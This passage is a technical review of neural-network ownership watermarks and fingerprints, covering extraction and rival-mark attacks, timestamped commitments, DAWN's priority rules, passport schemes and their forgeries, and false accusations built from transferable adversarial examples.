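| Owner's scheme | Task | Owner's mark (%) | Rival mark (%) | Result |
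|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | Traffic signs | 32.00 | 99.00 | Takeover |
| Noise pattern | Traffic signs | 24.05 | 99.00 | Takeover |
| Unrelated images, one class | Traffic signs | 60.72 | 98.00 | Takeover |
| DeepSigns | CIFAR-10 | 7.00 | 99.00 | Takeover |
| Passport | CIFAR-10 | 10.00 | 0.00 | Corruption |
| Entangled | Handwritten digits | 100.00 | 100.00 | Piracy |
| Abstract images | CIFAR-100 | 0.00 | 100.00 | Not counted: too much accuracy lost |

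Two schemes resisted takeover in particular cases. The passport scheme, designed to defeat counterfeit marks, prevented the rival mark from taking hold on the traffic signs and CIFAR-10. But the owner's mark had fallen to 6% and 10% respectively, so the owner would not have been able to prove ownership either. The entangled scheme trains the network to represent trigger images and ordinary images in similar ways. On the digits, the owner's mark survived extraction almost perfectly, but both marks ended at 100%, so the pirate's mark was as valid as the owner's.

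Most of the other failures had a different cause. On CIFAR-100, the rival mark led by at least 78 points under ten of the eleven schemes, but almost all of those models had lost too much accuracy to count. According to Lee and colleagues, removal attacks tend to do more damage to models for tasks with many classes. The original marks had not survived in these cases, but the attacker couldn't make an accurate enough copy with the images available. An attacker with more data might have managed it.

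The owner may still have evidence even when the rival mark has a large lead. With 43 classes of traffic sign, an unmarked classifier would match 32 or more of 100 random labels less than once in 10<sup>26</sup> tries. A judge who used this probability instead of a fixed threshold would find both marks in the first model in the table.

#### What the attacker can now submit

This attack undermines the courtroom test that led Lee and colleagues to propose it. The attacker has the extracted network before adding the rival mark. If extraction has removed the owner's mark, this network contains neither party's mark and works about as well as the disputed model, which is what the judge asks for. At this stage, the owner's mark was below 10% in 16 of the 55 models, again not counting any that had lost more than five points of accuracy.

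Both parties could then pass the test. The cross-check would give the bottom left result, which doesn't show which mark came first, and the disputed model would contain only the rival mark. Comparing parameters would further weaken the owner's claim. The attacker trained the disputed model directly from the extracted network, so those two would have similar parameters, while the owner's version would have quite different ones.

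The owner could still compare the models' answers or show that the extracted network inherited the original's unusual mistakes. But the test was supposed to settle the case without such evidence, and it can do that only if the owner's mark passes into an extracted copy.

### A mark that survives extraction

*DeepTracer*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, describes such a mark. They argue that extraction usually destroys watermarks because a network processes strange trigger images and ordinary images in largely separate parts, so someone who queries it with ordinary images copies only how it handles those. They make the trigger images out of ordinary ones, so that a copier can hardly learn the task without learning the mark.

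They build each trigger image by shrinking four pictures, each from a different class, and fitting them together into one of normal size. To choose the classes, they train an unmarked model, use it to compute a typical internal representation for each class, and sort the classes into four groups with similar representations. They then take the most central class in each group, so that together the four cover most of what the network has to recognise. For CIFAR-10, these were airplane, cat, horse and truck. They give all the composites the same label, the class to which the unmarked model assigns the lowest probability, which in this case was frog.

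The network trains on ordinary images and composites together, with a penalty that has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + L_{\text{mark}} + L_{\text{coupling}}.$$

The first part penalises wrong answers on ordinary images, and the second penalises any answer other than "frog" for a composite. The coupling term pulls the network's outputs for each class towards a common centre and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. Since the composites are labelled as frogs, their outputs end up among those of real frogs.

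After training, the owner selects the composites that will serve as evidence. They run an extraction attack on their own model and keep only the composites that both the marked model and the extracted copy classify as frogs but the unmarked model does not. They then use the 2,000 that the extracted copy classifies with the highest confidence.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the mark reached 82.30% in an extracted copy with the composites alone. Adding the coupling term raised this to 94.61%, and selecting the best composites raised it to 98.75%. Most of the effect therefore came from the composite images. Under the same extraction attack, the abstract images of Adi and colleagues reached 43.78%. The entangled scheme reached only 13.02%, although it had done well on Lee and colleagues' digits.

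Some attacks weaken the mark more than others. On CIFAR-100, it fell to 31.50% under one form of extraction in which the copier sees only the model's top answer. Yang and colleagues use a threshold of 20%, chosen after testing many marked and unmarked models. The usual binomial calculation doesn't apply because the owner selects the trigger images after seeing how models respond to them, so the evidence against false claims has to come from other models. CIFAR-10 classifiers that the team trained separately with a different DeepTracer mark gave the owner's label for at most 7.64% of the trigger images. Two honest developers who used the method would therefore be unlikely to find their marks in each other's models.

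#### Two different orders of attack

In their test with two marks, Yang and colleagues got nearly the opposite result to Lee and colleagues. The owner's mark scored between 95% and 100% in the final models, and the rival mark scored about 11% or less. However, the attackers in the two studies did different things.

| | Lee and colleagues | *DeepTracer* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's images | Half of the test set and images from other collections | The owner's training images |
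| Apparent order | Extraction, then rival mark | Rival mark, then extraction |
| Owner's mark | Eleven earlier schemes | Composite images |
| Accuracy limit | Loss of no more than five points | None reported for this test |

In Yang and colleagues' brief description, the attacker used some of the training images to embed a rival mark and the rest for extraction, and the reported scores come from the final extracted models. This suggests that the attacker embedded the rival mark first and that it then had to survive extraction, as the owner's mark did. Extraction would probably remove an ordinary trigger set, whoever had added it. The rival mark's low score may therefore reflect the order of the attack more than any ability of the owner's mark to block rivals.

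A sensible attacker would follow Lee and colleagues' order and add the rival mark last, so that no later step erases it. Nobody has tried this against DeepTracer. The owner's mark would probably survive the extraction, and there is no obvious reason a rival trigger set added afterwards would fail. The model would then carry both marks, so the result would be piracy instead of takeover. An attacker might also use their own composites, which could make the rival mark survive extraction too.

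The accuracy figures for the copies in the two-mark test are also missing, so it is unclear whether anyone would have wanted to claim them. In Yang and colleagues' main extraction tests on CIFAR-100, the owner's model was right 50.72% of the time and no copy exceeded 34.18%. Lee and colleagues would not have counted those copies as successful thefts. The two-mark test may have produced better copies, since the attacker had the owner's training images.

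If the owner's mark survives, Lee and colleagues' courtroom test becomes useful again. The attacker's extracted network would contain the owner's mark before the attacker added the rival one, so the attacker could not present it as unmarked. The DeepTracer owner trains composites into the model from the start, so they have no unmarked version of it, only the separate unmarked model they used to choose the classes. On CIFAR-10, the unmarked model's accuracy was 85.31%, against 85.59% for the marked one. However, the disputed model was not derived from the unmarked one, so the marked model would be better evidence if the judge accepts a copy that merely lacks the rival's mark.

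The attacker could still try to clean the extracted copy before submitting it. Yang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how the composites were made and which four classes they came from. The attacker made similar images, gave them random labels and fine-tuned an extracted CIFAR-10 model on them. The owner's mark fell to 27.10%, above the team's 20% threshold but below a stricter one. In the courtroom test, a low threshold helps the owner verify the mark in the disputed model and stops the attacker from passing off a partly cleaned copy as unmarked.

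## Registering a watermark before the model is released

Lee and colleagues' courtroom test depends on which models the two parties can produce, and an attacker who learns to remove the owner's watermark from a stolen copy can produce a suitable model during the case. If the owner registered a watermark before the theft, the judge has evidence that the attacker cannot create afterwards.

### Committing to a trigger set

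In the procedure of Adi and colleagues, the owner commits to every trigger image and every label separately, with a fresh random string for each:

$$c_i = \mathrm{Com}(t_i, r_i), \qquad d_i = \mathrm{Com}(y_i, s_i).$$

Here $t_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and $r_i$ and $s_i$ are the random strings. A list of 100 images gives 200 commitments. The random strings matter most for the labels. There are only ten classes, so if the code were computed from the label alone, anybody could compute it for each class and see which one matched. Keeping $s_i$ secret prevents this.

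The owner publishes the 200 codes and keeps the images, labels and strings secret. Adi and colleagues suggest publishing the codes on a bulletin board that records the time of each entry, such as a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. The owner then trains the model to return the chosen labels for the secret images. In a dispute, the owner reveals the images, labels and strings to the judge. The claim succeeds if they match every code, the labels are wrong for their images, and the disputed model returns all but a small agreed share of those labels.

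To be protected from piracy, the owner has to publish the codes before anybody else can get a copy of the model, not just before the judge's check.

### Who supplies the date

In the null embedding of Li and colleagues, the string that the owner signs to generate the pattern also includes a date, but the owner writes that date. The judge's algorithm checks the signature and the pattern and never compares the date with an outside record. The signature shows who signed the string but not when, so a pirate can write "1 January" in a string signed in April and the signature will still be valid.

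Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider an attacker who adds a second watermark to a marked model and claims to own it. They conclude that settling the dispute requires additional evidence, such as an authorised timestamp. In their simplest protocol, the owner requests a key from a notary, a verification centre that both parties accept. The notary returns a key that contains the current time. The owner embeds this key in the model, so the watermark carries a date that the owner did not choose.

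#### Keys that are older than the mark

Both of these outside dates apply to the key, which can be much older than the mark. Suppose a pirate publishes commitments to a random list on 5 January, before the owner has finished a model. The owner registers a list on 20 January and releases the marked model in March. The pirate downloads the model and trains their own list into it. Both lists now verify, and the pirate's is 15 days older. The pirate could keep a stock of old lists, or of old keys from the notary, and use a different one for each stolen model.

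To prevent this, the owner can include the model in the commitment. In the general procedure that Liu and colleagues describe, one commitment covers the claimant's identity, the model and the trigger set. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026), in *MeMark*, use a similar one. Leaving out a fixed tag and some formatting, it is

$$c = H\big(\text{key} \,\|\, \text{owner} \,\|\, \text{release} \,\|\, H(M)\big),$$

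where $H$ is a hash function, $M$ is the file of the marked model and the bars join the pieces together. The owner has to mark the model first, because the hash must cover the finished file. They then send $c$ to an external timestamp service before publishing the model. Including the owner's identity means that somebody who later sees the opened key cannot present the old code as their own.

The hash is useful only if the judge asks for the registered file, recomputes its hash and compares the file with the disputed model. Otherwise, the pirate could have registered the January list together with an unrelated model that contained it. The owner also has to keep the exact file, since changing a single bit changes the hash. An owner who kept only a compressed copy could no longer produce a file that matches the registered hash.

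### Two keys in a spiking network

Riaño and colleagues also tested whether a second mark displaces the first. Their method is for spiking neural networks, whose units send each other brief pulses instead of continuous numbers. Each unit builds up an internal charge and fires when the charge crosses a threshold. The owner chooses a secret input and a set of units, and trains the network so that, on this input, each chosen unit's charge is above the threshold to encode a 1 and below it to encode a 0.

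Riaño and colleagues embedded a second, independently generated key in models that already carried one. In a small network of 0.97 million parameters, the first key still had no wrong bits. In SpikeGPT, a language model with 215.4 million parameters, the first key's readings did not change. They give no score for the second key, but conclude that both keys may verify on the same saved model and that the order has to come from the commitments rather than from the model. Adi and colleagues had hoped that fine-tuning would expose the later mark.

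Their results also give owners a reason to prefer a dated commitment over the courtroom test with an unmarked model. In one experiment, an attacker with the exact unmarked version used it to undo the largest 0.1% of the changes made by marking. The share of wrong bits in the main mark rose from 11.9% to 25.0%, and the model worked almost as well as before. An unmarked version that leaked from a court could therefore help a later thief damage the mark. An owner who relies on the commitment has to show the judge only the marked version, which is already public if the model has been published.

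### DAWN's rules for competing claims

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019), a scheme against model extraction, has the most detailed rules on priority. The owner's service gives wrong answers to a small share of each customer's queries, less than 0.5% in the experiments, and uses a secret key to choose which ones. A customer who trains a copy on the answers also trains it on the wrong ones, and those queries with their wrong answers become a trigger set specific to that customer. For a task with ten classes, 109 such queries are enough. Even if the judge accepts a match on half of them, an unrelated model would pass by chance less than once in 10<sup>19</sup> tries.

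The owner publishes a hash of the model and, for each customer, a hash of the trigger set linked to that model. Four rules then govern disputes:

- A registered trigger set is valid only if the owner published it after the hash of the model.
- The accused can contest the claim only if they have published a hash of their own model.
- The trigger set can show copying only if the accused published that hash after the owner's, or never published one.
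- If both sides claim to be first, the model whose commitment appeared first counts as the original.

The judge receives the owner's model and the trigger set in confidence. The judge recomputes both hashes, checks their order on the bulletin board and tests whether the suspect model gives the registered wrong answers. The owner's model must give different answers, because the mark exists only in the copy.

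An accused party who contests the verdict must give the judge the model they registered. The judge sends it the trigger inputs, checks that it answers exactly as the disputed service does, and then compares the registration dates. This makes it hard for a pirate to register an unrelated model early and later present it as the source of the disputed one, because the unrelated model would have to give the same wrong answers, which the owner's secret key had not yet generated when the pirate registered it.

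The rules have a gap because they do not require the owner to register the trigger set before the accused registers a model. Suppose an accuser registers a model in January and an innocent developer registers a different one in March. In April, the accuser compares the two, collects inputs on which they disagree and registers these with the innocent model's answers as labels. Szyller and colleagues know of this trick, but under their rules as written, every check would succeed and the innocent developer would lose the appeal because March is later than January. Liu and colleagues' version of the procedure closes the gap by including the trigger set in the commitment, so the judge would see that the accuser fixed the set after the developer had registered.

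### Three orders of registration

DAWN's last rule favours whoever registers first, even if someone else trained the model. Suppose the owner finishes a marked model on 10 January and publishes its parameters on 1 March. The attacker downloads them on 5 March and adds a rival mark, and the parties go before a judge in June. Each party has registered a commitment that includes a hash of its own model.

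| | Owner registers | Attacker registers | DAWN's rule favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner registers before release | 20 January | 20 March | Owner |
| Owner registers only after the theft | 12 March | 20 March | Owner |
| Attacker registers first | 2 April | 20 March | Attacker |

In the top row, the owner has strong evidence. The attacker did not have the model on 20 January, so they could not have registered a copy of it by then.

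The owner also wins in the middle row, but the date is much weaker evidence because anybody could have downloaded, marked and registered the model by 12 March. The eight days between the two entries show only that the owner registered first, and another thief who registered on 10 March would have beaten them both.

In the bottom row, the attacker counts as the maker under DAWN's rule. The owner's best evidence is then the release itself, because anyone who kept the file from 1 March has an earlier copy without the rival mark. The rule excludes this evidence because only published commitments count. A judge would do better to treat a public release as a registration of the released file. This would not help an owner who offers the model only through an interface, since nobody outside the company would have a file to show.

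Registering before release may still be too late if the thief is an insider. If an insider copied the model on 12 January and registered it on 15 January, their entry would predate one the owner made on 20 January. The owner should register as soon as they have trained the mark. They could also register intermediate versions during training, which a thief who took only the finished model would not have.

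#### What an early date proves

An early registration date proves that somebody had fixed the key by then. If the commitment also covers the model's file, it proves that the file existed by then. It does not prove who trained the model, because the registrant may be the developer but could also be an employee, a customer or a thief who registered it before the developer did. In *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, Li and Shen (2025) watermark networks that process graphs such as molecules. They similarly write that passing the watermark test supports a claim about a model's provenance but does not by itself establish legal ownership.

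A date on the key alone does not prove that the registrant had a model at the time, as the pirate's stock of old lists shows. It also does not prove that anyone trained the mark into the disputed model, because a claimant can register a counterfeit mark early too.

The registration date is most useful for ruling out ownership claims. If the owner's entry includes the model and predates any possible leak, the pirate needs an even older record to support a claim of having made the model first, and will not have one. If the owner's entry came later, the judge has to consider how each party could have obtained the model before that date, and cannot determine this from the register.

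### Who keeps the register

Li, Wang and Liew find several weaknesses in relying on a single notary. Its proofs are valid only among people who recognise it, flooding it with requests can stop its work, and a breach puts every verification at risk. A dishonest notary could presumably also issue a key with a false date.

The proposed alternative is a community of computers. The owner signs and broadcasts a message containing the time and separate hashes of the key, the procedure for reading the mark and a description of the model's architecture. The members use a consensus protocol, a method for many computers to agree on one record, to settle when the message appeared. In a dispute, the owner broadcasts the suspect model and the key itself, volunteers run the test, and the community votes on the result. Members who run tests correctly earn credits to use for their own requests.

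This removes the single point of failure but makes each verification use more resources. If the mark is in the weights, every volunteer has to download the entire model. The registered message covers the architecture but not the trained parameters, and many models share an architecture such as ResNet-50. A pirate with an old entry for that architecture could train the key from that entry into any stolen ResNet-50.

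If registration is cheap, a claimant can also register many keys. Riaño and colleagues warn that this makes it more likely that one of them will later match another model. They accept a key when at least 51 of its 64 bits match. If an unrelated model's bits behave like coin tosses, a random key will pass about once in a million tries, so a claimant who had already registered a million keys could expect about one match. A fee for each entry would discourage this. The judge could also ask how many keys a claimant has registered and raise the threshold accordingly.

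An owner can send the code to several registers in different countries, because the code reveals nothing about the key. An attacker who wanted an earlier date would then have to corrupt more than one register.

There is little sign that developers register watermarks before release. Liu and colleagues surveyed 16 schemes in 2023 and found that most did not require a timestamped commitment, naming DAWN as the only exception. They also knew of no existing model that had one. They call timestamping a strong assumption because it requires another trusted party or a blockchain. In 2026, Riaño and colleagues made timestamping part of their protocol but did not name a service to provide it, and their experiments test the watermark, not the registration. The case for registering watermarks rests on hypothetical disputes, and it is unclear how much weight a court would give to such a record.

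### After the owner opens the key

To use a commitment, the owner has to reveal what it contains. Adi and colleagues point out that anyone who then learns the trigger set can retrain the model on those images and remove the mark. A trustworthy judge will keep the trigger set secret. Szyller and colleagues suggest that the judge could even be a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. In the community protocol, however, an eavesdropper can pick up the revealed key and remove the mark, which Li, Wang and Liew call a spoil attack.

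The simplest protection is to put several watermarks into the model, register them all before release and reveal only one in each dispute. Adi and colleagues proposed this in 2018. Li and colleagues later reported that a model can hold several null embeddings without losing accuracy if the owner adds them all during the original training.

Spare marks help only if removing one leaves the others intact. Li, Wang and Liew tested this on a ResNet-50 by embedding 50 marks, spoiling one at random and counting how many could still be verified. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10.

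| Scheme | Accuracy lost by spoiling a mark (%) | Marks that fit in the model | Marks still valid after spoiling one of 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | 0.2 | 1,000 or more | 95.3 |
| Random triggers | 0.1 | 312 | 41.0 |
| Wonder Filter | 0.1 | 473 | 36.1 |
| ATGF | 0.2 | 300 | 90.4 |
| MTL-Sign | 4.5 | 1,000 or more | 78.0 |

The scheme in the top row is a simple version of Uchida and colleagues' method that replaces 20 parameters. Wonder Filter is an early form of null embedding. Li, Wang and Liew, or members of their team, designed the other two named schemes, ATGF and MTL-Sign. ATGF uses triggers, while a judge can read MTL-Sign only with access to the model's internals.

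With random triggers, spoiling one mark left only about 20 of the 50 valid. If each further attack left the same share valid, about eight would remain after the second attack and three after the third. Wonder Filter did slightly worse, so although one model can hold several null embeddings, the spares may not last. Marks in the weights survived much better, but a suspect who provides access only through an interface can keep the judge from reading them.

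Li, Wang and Liew's counts of how many marks fit in a model are also generous, because they kept adding marks until the model made twice as many mistakes on ordinary inputs as the original. An owner who cared about accuracy would stop much sooner.

An owner could also reveal only part of a key. In their small network, Riaño and colleagues gave an attacker the secret input and three quarters of a 32-bit key. The attacker reversed every bit they knew, but the remaining eight stayed correct. Eight bits are weak evidence, since an unrelated model would match them once in 256 tries, so an owner would need a longer key. The same network held 128 bits without error. The commitment would also have to change, because an owner who commits to a single hash of the whole key must reveal all of it. Adi and colleagues use a separate code for every image and label, which lets an owner reveal some and keep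 the rest secret.

Adi and colleagues use this in a more ambitious proposal, a zero-knowledge proof that the model gives the committed labels. The judge also has to know that the labels are wrong, which requires someone to look at the images. The owner therefore commits to about four times as many images as the scheme needs, and the judge picks roughly half at random for the owner to open for inspection. Each correctly labelled image has an even chance of being picked, so an owner who slipped in 20 of them would escape notice about once in a million tries. The unopened images stay secret and are used in the proof, which the owner can repeat in later disputes. Adi and colleagues only sketched this method and left a practically efficient version as an open problem.

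## Rival marks found or forged without retraining

Registering a mark before release protects an owner from pirates who train a rival mark into a stolen copy. A claimant can instead counterfeit a mark without changing the model. They search for inputs or a key that already produce the response they need, then tell the judge that they trained the model to respond that way.

A counterfeit mark made without retraining is harder to expose than one trained into the model. The owner can't rebut it by producing their own copy of the published model, because that copy is identical to the rival's and the counterfeit verifies on both.

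### Counterfeits computed from a finished model

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged second watermarks for CIFAR-10 classifiers without changing the weights. The classifiers had already been marked with the schemes of Uchida and colleagues and of Adi and colleagues. To forge the message in the weights, they searched for a secret matrix that would extract a new 256-bit string from the existing weights. To forge the trigger set, they searched for faint noise patterns that would make the classifier give randomly chosen labels to ordinary-looking images. Both forgeries verified at 100%. The searches took about 50 and 100 seconds respectively, or 2.5% and 5% of the classifier's training time, and used none of the training images.

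Fine-tuning did not reveal which marks were counterfeit. When Fan and colleagues retrained the networks for CIFAR-100, accuracy fell to 25.0% on the real trigger set and 27.8% on the counterfeit one. After retraining for Caltech-101, another photograph collection, the figures were 43.6% and 46.8%. The real and counterfeit messages in the weights all stayed at 100%. A judge who compared how well the marks survived would have learned nothing from the messages and would have slightly favoured the counterfeit trigger set.

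Fan and colleagues call a scheme invertible if somebody can take a finished model and derive a new mark that verifies, without making the model worse at its task. They argue that every scheme is invertible if the model's performance doesn't depend on the mark. In their proof, the attacker keeps the weights fixed, so performance cannot change, and adjusts the key until the verification error is as small as possible.

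The proof assumes that the smallest error is small enough to pass. This assumption is safe for the 2017 scheme but not for NeuralMark, whose hash can make a mark non-invertible in practice even though the model's performance doesn't depend on the key. Fan and colleagues instead made the model depend on the mark to work.

### Passports

In many image classifiers, a layer multiplies the output of each filter by a scale factor, $\gamma$, and adds a bias, $\beta$. Training sets these numbers, and the developer stores them with the other parameters. Fan and colleagues leave them out of the file and compute them from two secret arrays, $P_\gamma$ and $P_\beta$, which together make up a passport:

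$$\gamma = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\gamma), \qquad \beta = \mathrm{Avg}(W * P_\beta).$$

Here $W$ stands for the layer's filters. The network applies them to the passport as if it were an image and averages each filter's results into a single number. Somebody who steals the weights but not the passport lacks the right scale factors, and the network works badly without them.

The signs of the scale factors also carry a message, one bit per filter. The owner adds a penalty during training:

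$$R = \sum_i \max(\gamma_0 - \gamma_i b_i,\ 0),$$

where $b_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on the bit, and $\gamma_0$ is 0.1. The penalty disappears only when every scale factor has the right sign and lies at least 0.1 away from zero. To check a claim, the judge reads the signs and measures the model's accuracy with the claimant's passport. A forged passport should betray itself by low accuracy.

An owner can give the passport to every customer, but then the model runs about 10% slower and many people know the secret. Alternatively, the owner can train the network to work with either ordinary scale factors or the passport, and release only the ordinary version. This more than doubled the training time.

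With the right passport, AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled 90.91% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 91.12% for a version without passports. With random passports, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as guessing. Fan and colleagues then gave the attacker the original training data and let them fit new scale factors to the fixed weights. The attacker's best accuracy was 84% for AlexNet and 70% for ResNet-18.

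They concluded that nobody could keep the original accuracy with a counterfeit passport. Based on these tests, they proposed accepting a passport if it brought accuracy within 3 points of the original for AlexNet and 20 points for ResNet-18. The 20-point margin is generous to forgers, because the ResNet-18 scored 94.62% with its real passport and a substitute that reached 75% would pass.

#### Substitutes that work

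Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *REFIT*, did much better than that in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*. They first tested whether other passports could work at all by starting a ResNet-18's scale factors from different combinations of signs and retraining it on the full training set. Accuracy returned to nearly the original 94.70%, although only about 60% of the signs matched the owner's. The network evidently had many workable sets of scale factors. Earlier attackers had probably missed them because a scale factor that starts well away from zero rarely changes sign during training.

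Chen and colleagues then used a more flexible search, with no more than 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images.

| Network | Passport layers | Accuracy with the owner's passport (%) | Accuracy with the substitute (%) | Signs that differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 5 | 88.88 | 88.20 | 80.30 |
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 94.89 | 94.94 | 25.00 |
| ResNet-18 | 10 | 94.30 | 92.87 | 38.55 |
| ResNet-18 | 18 | 94.81 | 92.11 | 46.79 |

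All four substitutes fall within the margins Fan and colleagues had set. The ResNet-18 with one passport layer might still make a judge suspicious, because three quarters of the forger's signs agree with the owner's, while two unrelated messages would agree in only about half of their bits. The attack also worked with images the owner had never used. With 10,000 of them, a ResNet-18 reached 92.17% accuracy, less than a point below the original. The attack was weaker on Caltech-256, a harder collection with more classes, where accuracy fell from 55.43% to 47.85% in a network with ten passport layers.

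Chen and colleagues suggest hiding the passport layers at secret positions, or putting the mark in the network's activations instead of its weights. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack's setting did not include timestamped commitments. With these, an owner who registered the real passport before release would have the earlier entry.

#### Tying the passport to a hash

Later designs also use hashes. In *Steganographic Passport*, Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024) compute the message from a hash of the owner's passport, so neither the owner nor a forger can choose the two separately. *CHIP* (2025) explains why this helps even after the real passport has leaked. A forger may find a different passport with which the model works equally well, but that passport will not hash to the owner's message.

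A forger who wants their own message could pick any passport, hash it, and then try to force the scale factors to take the resulting signs. According to Cui and colleagues, the 2023 attack could do this to existing designs because a small adjustable network sat between the passport and the scale factors and could absorb the change. They therefore train that network and the layer's filters together, so that altering one disturbs the other. They report that their method withstood known attacks better than earlier passports did, but Fan and colleagues could have made a similar claim in 2019, and the result doesn't rule out new attacks.

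*SEAL* (2025) applies passports to adapters, small sets of extra weights trained to adapt a language model to a task. To keep the adapted model's performance, a forger would need a passport more than 60% similar to the real one, which *SEAL* describes as practically impossible while the passport is secret. This is a good argument that guessing would fail, but Chen and colleagues made substitute passports for image classifiers without guessing, and these worked without resembling the original.

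### Lists prepared before the model exists

All of these forgers have access to the disputed model. Liu and colleagues studied an accuser who has never seen it and registers a counterfeit mark before an innocent developer has trained the model.

The accuser relies on adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that make a model give a wrong answer. Such inputs often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one classifier also fools others trained for the same task. The accuser trains a classifier and a few helper models, prepares 100 images that mislead all of them in the same way, and registers the images, the wrong labels and the classifier. When someone else later releases a classifier for that task, it gives most of the images the same wrong labels. To a judge, it looks like a stolen copy of the accuser's model that still carries the model's trigger set.

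Liu and colleagues tried this against six schemes. Four are watermarks: the abstract images of Adi and colleagues, the entangled scheme, DAWN, and a scheme whose trigger images look like ordinary training images. The other two use fingerprints, evidence that the owner computes from a finished model without changing it. In the first, the owner searches for adversarial examples that fool the model and its copies but not independent models. A false accuser drops the requirement that the examples not fool independent models. The second, dataset inference, tests whether the suspect trained on the accuser's data.

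In the hardest setting, the accuser and the developer used different network designs and different images. The targets were a CIFAR-10 classifier, a classifier for ten classes of ImageNet photographs, and Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises features of faces. The table lists two thresholds, followed by the false claim's score. The first threshold is the average one that Liu and colleagues prefer, and the second is based only on extracted copies. For dataset inference, the numbers are statistical effect sizes rather than match rates.

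| Scheme | CIFAR-10: thresholds | CIFAR-10: score | ImageNet: thresholds | ImageNet: score | Rekognition: thresholds | Rekognition: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images | 29.0 / 48.0 | 94.3 | 23.5 / 32.0 | 72.6 | 42.4 / 59.0 | 68.4 |
| Entangled | 32.9 / 64.0 | 69.3 | 37.5 / 63.0 | 87.6 | 2.9 / 2.0 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary-looking triggers | 61.5 / 100.0 | 94.3 | 65.0 / 100.0 | 72.6 | 55.5 / 56.0 | 68.4 |
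| DAWN | 38.5 / 76.0 | 69.3 | 42.5 / 82.0 | 87.6 | 26.0 / 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Adversarial fingerprint | 57.5 / 87.0 | 94.3 | 30.0 / 46.0 | 72.6 | 28.5 / 36.0 | 68.4 |
| Dataset inference | 81.4 / 72.8 | 100.0 | 69.6 / 62.6 | 100.0 | 14.1 / 8.2 | 99.9 |

Every false claim passed the average threshold, and all but three passed the extraction threshold. The three that failed were the ordinary-looking triggers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and DAWN on CIFAR-10.

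Once the accuser had trained the helper models, preparing a list took less than 20 minutes on one processor. The accuser's classifier can also be less accurate than the one they are claiming. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose classifier had 75.0% accuracy beat every average threshold when claiming a model with 86.3% accuracy. The accuser needs data similar to the developer's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

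#### What an early date leaves open

Suppose the accuser registers in January and the developer trains a model in March. The accuser's commitment really is two months older than the model. Liu and colleagues' version of the registration procedure stops an accuser from compiling a list by comparing two existing models, but it doesn't help when the accuser fixed the list before there was a second model to compare.

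The usual binomial formula doesn't apply here, because the accuser chose the list after studying other models that answer in the same way. By that formula, an unrelated ten-class model would match 94 of 100 random labels about 6 times in 10<sup>86</sup>, so a judge who relied on it would be almost certain of a theft that never happened.

An early date therefore rules out a list made to fit this particular model, but the judge has to examine the list itself to rule out one that would fit many models.

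### Trying the list on innocent models

The most direct check is to train several independent models for the same task and run the accuser's list on them. If they all test as stolen, the judge can throw out the claim. Liu and colleagues consider this more effective than asking the accuser to prove they followed the prescribed procedure. Such cryptographic proofs exist, but with a trigger set, the accuser can choose bad images before the proof begins. With a fingerprint, the proof would have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which would take an overwhelming amount of computation.

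The check works because false claims exploit a threshold that the judge calculated with an honest list. On CIFAR-10, independent models scored at most 10% on an honest set of abstract images, but one scored 94.3% on the accuser's list.

But an accuser might query the judge's models and learn enough to prepare a list that fails on them but still works on others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge limit the number of claims or charge for them. The judge could also train new models after the accuser has registered the list, so that the accuser could not query them beforehand. This is quick for CIFAR-10, where training one model took 18 minutes. For a large language model, the judge would have to use models that other people have published, many of which derive from the same few base models.

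The check also depends on the registration date. If the accused developer never registered and the accuser could study the finished model, the accuser can tailor the list to that model alone. Independent models will then fail the forged list, just as they would fail a genuine one.

### Taking the choice away from the claimant

A judge can instead restrict what claimants may choose. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for fingerprints. The paper first shows that many existing fingerprints, which compare two models' outputs on a list of inputs, accept lists of very easy images that nearly every model classifies correctly and with great confidence. For one method, tested on classifiers of dog breeds, such a list reduced the average distance between the accuser's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies were 0.108 away, so the independent models appeared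 more similar to the accuser's model than real copies did.

In *FIT-Print*, the owner registers a 256-bit picture in advance, such as a small logo, and adjusts the test images until the model's outputs on them reproduce that picture. A suspect model counts as a copy if fewer than 31.6% of the bits are wrong, which would happen by chance about once in a billion tries. The method flagged all 48 copies and made no false accusations in 144 comparisons with independent models. Shao and colleagues also tested an accuser who used independent models to try to make the images work on other models too, and the error rates on innocent models hardly changed.

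Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, object that images made for a fixed target can still transfer, though with more difficulty. Liu and colleagues' results partly support this. Their false claims against the entangled scheme and DAWN also had to produce particular wrong labels, and still transferred 68% to 88% of the time in the hardest setting. Matching 256 bits is harder than producing one particular label per image, but the accuser in Shao and colleagues' test used helper models trained on ImageNet. An accuser with helpers trained for the target model's own task might do better.

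#### Answers computed from a hash

Hashes can fix the answers too. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, propose this for language models. The owner writes ten questions, $Q$, and a list of 256 short answers, $R$, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash determines which answer belongs to question $q_i$:

$$\text{answer number} = H(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R) \bmod 256.$$

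The owner trains the model to give answers determined by a hash of all ten questions, so changing a word in one question changes the required answers to all of them. A false accuser can no longer rephrase a question until models give the answer they want, because each rephrasing changes the required answer. Li and colleagues apply the same idea to the inputs by computing their patterns from a signature.

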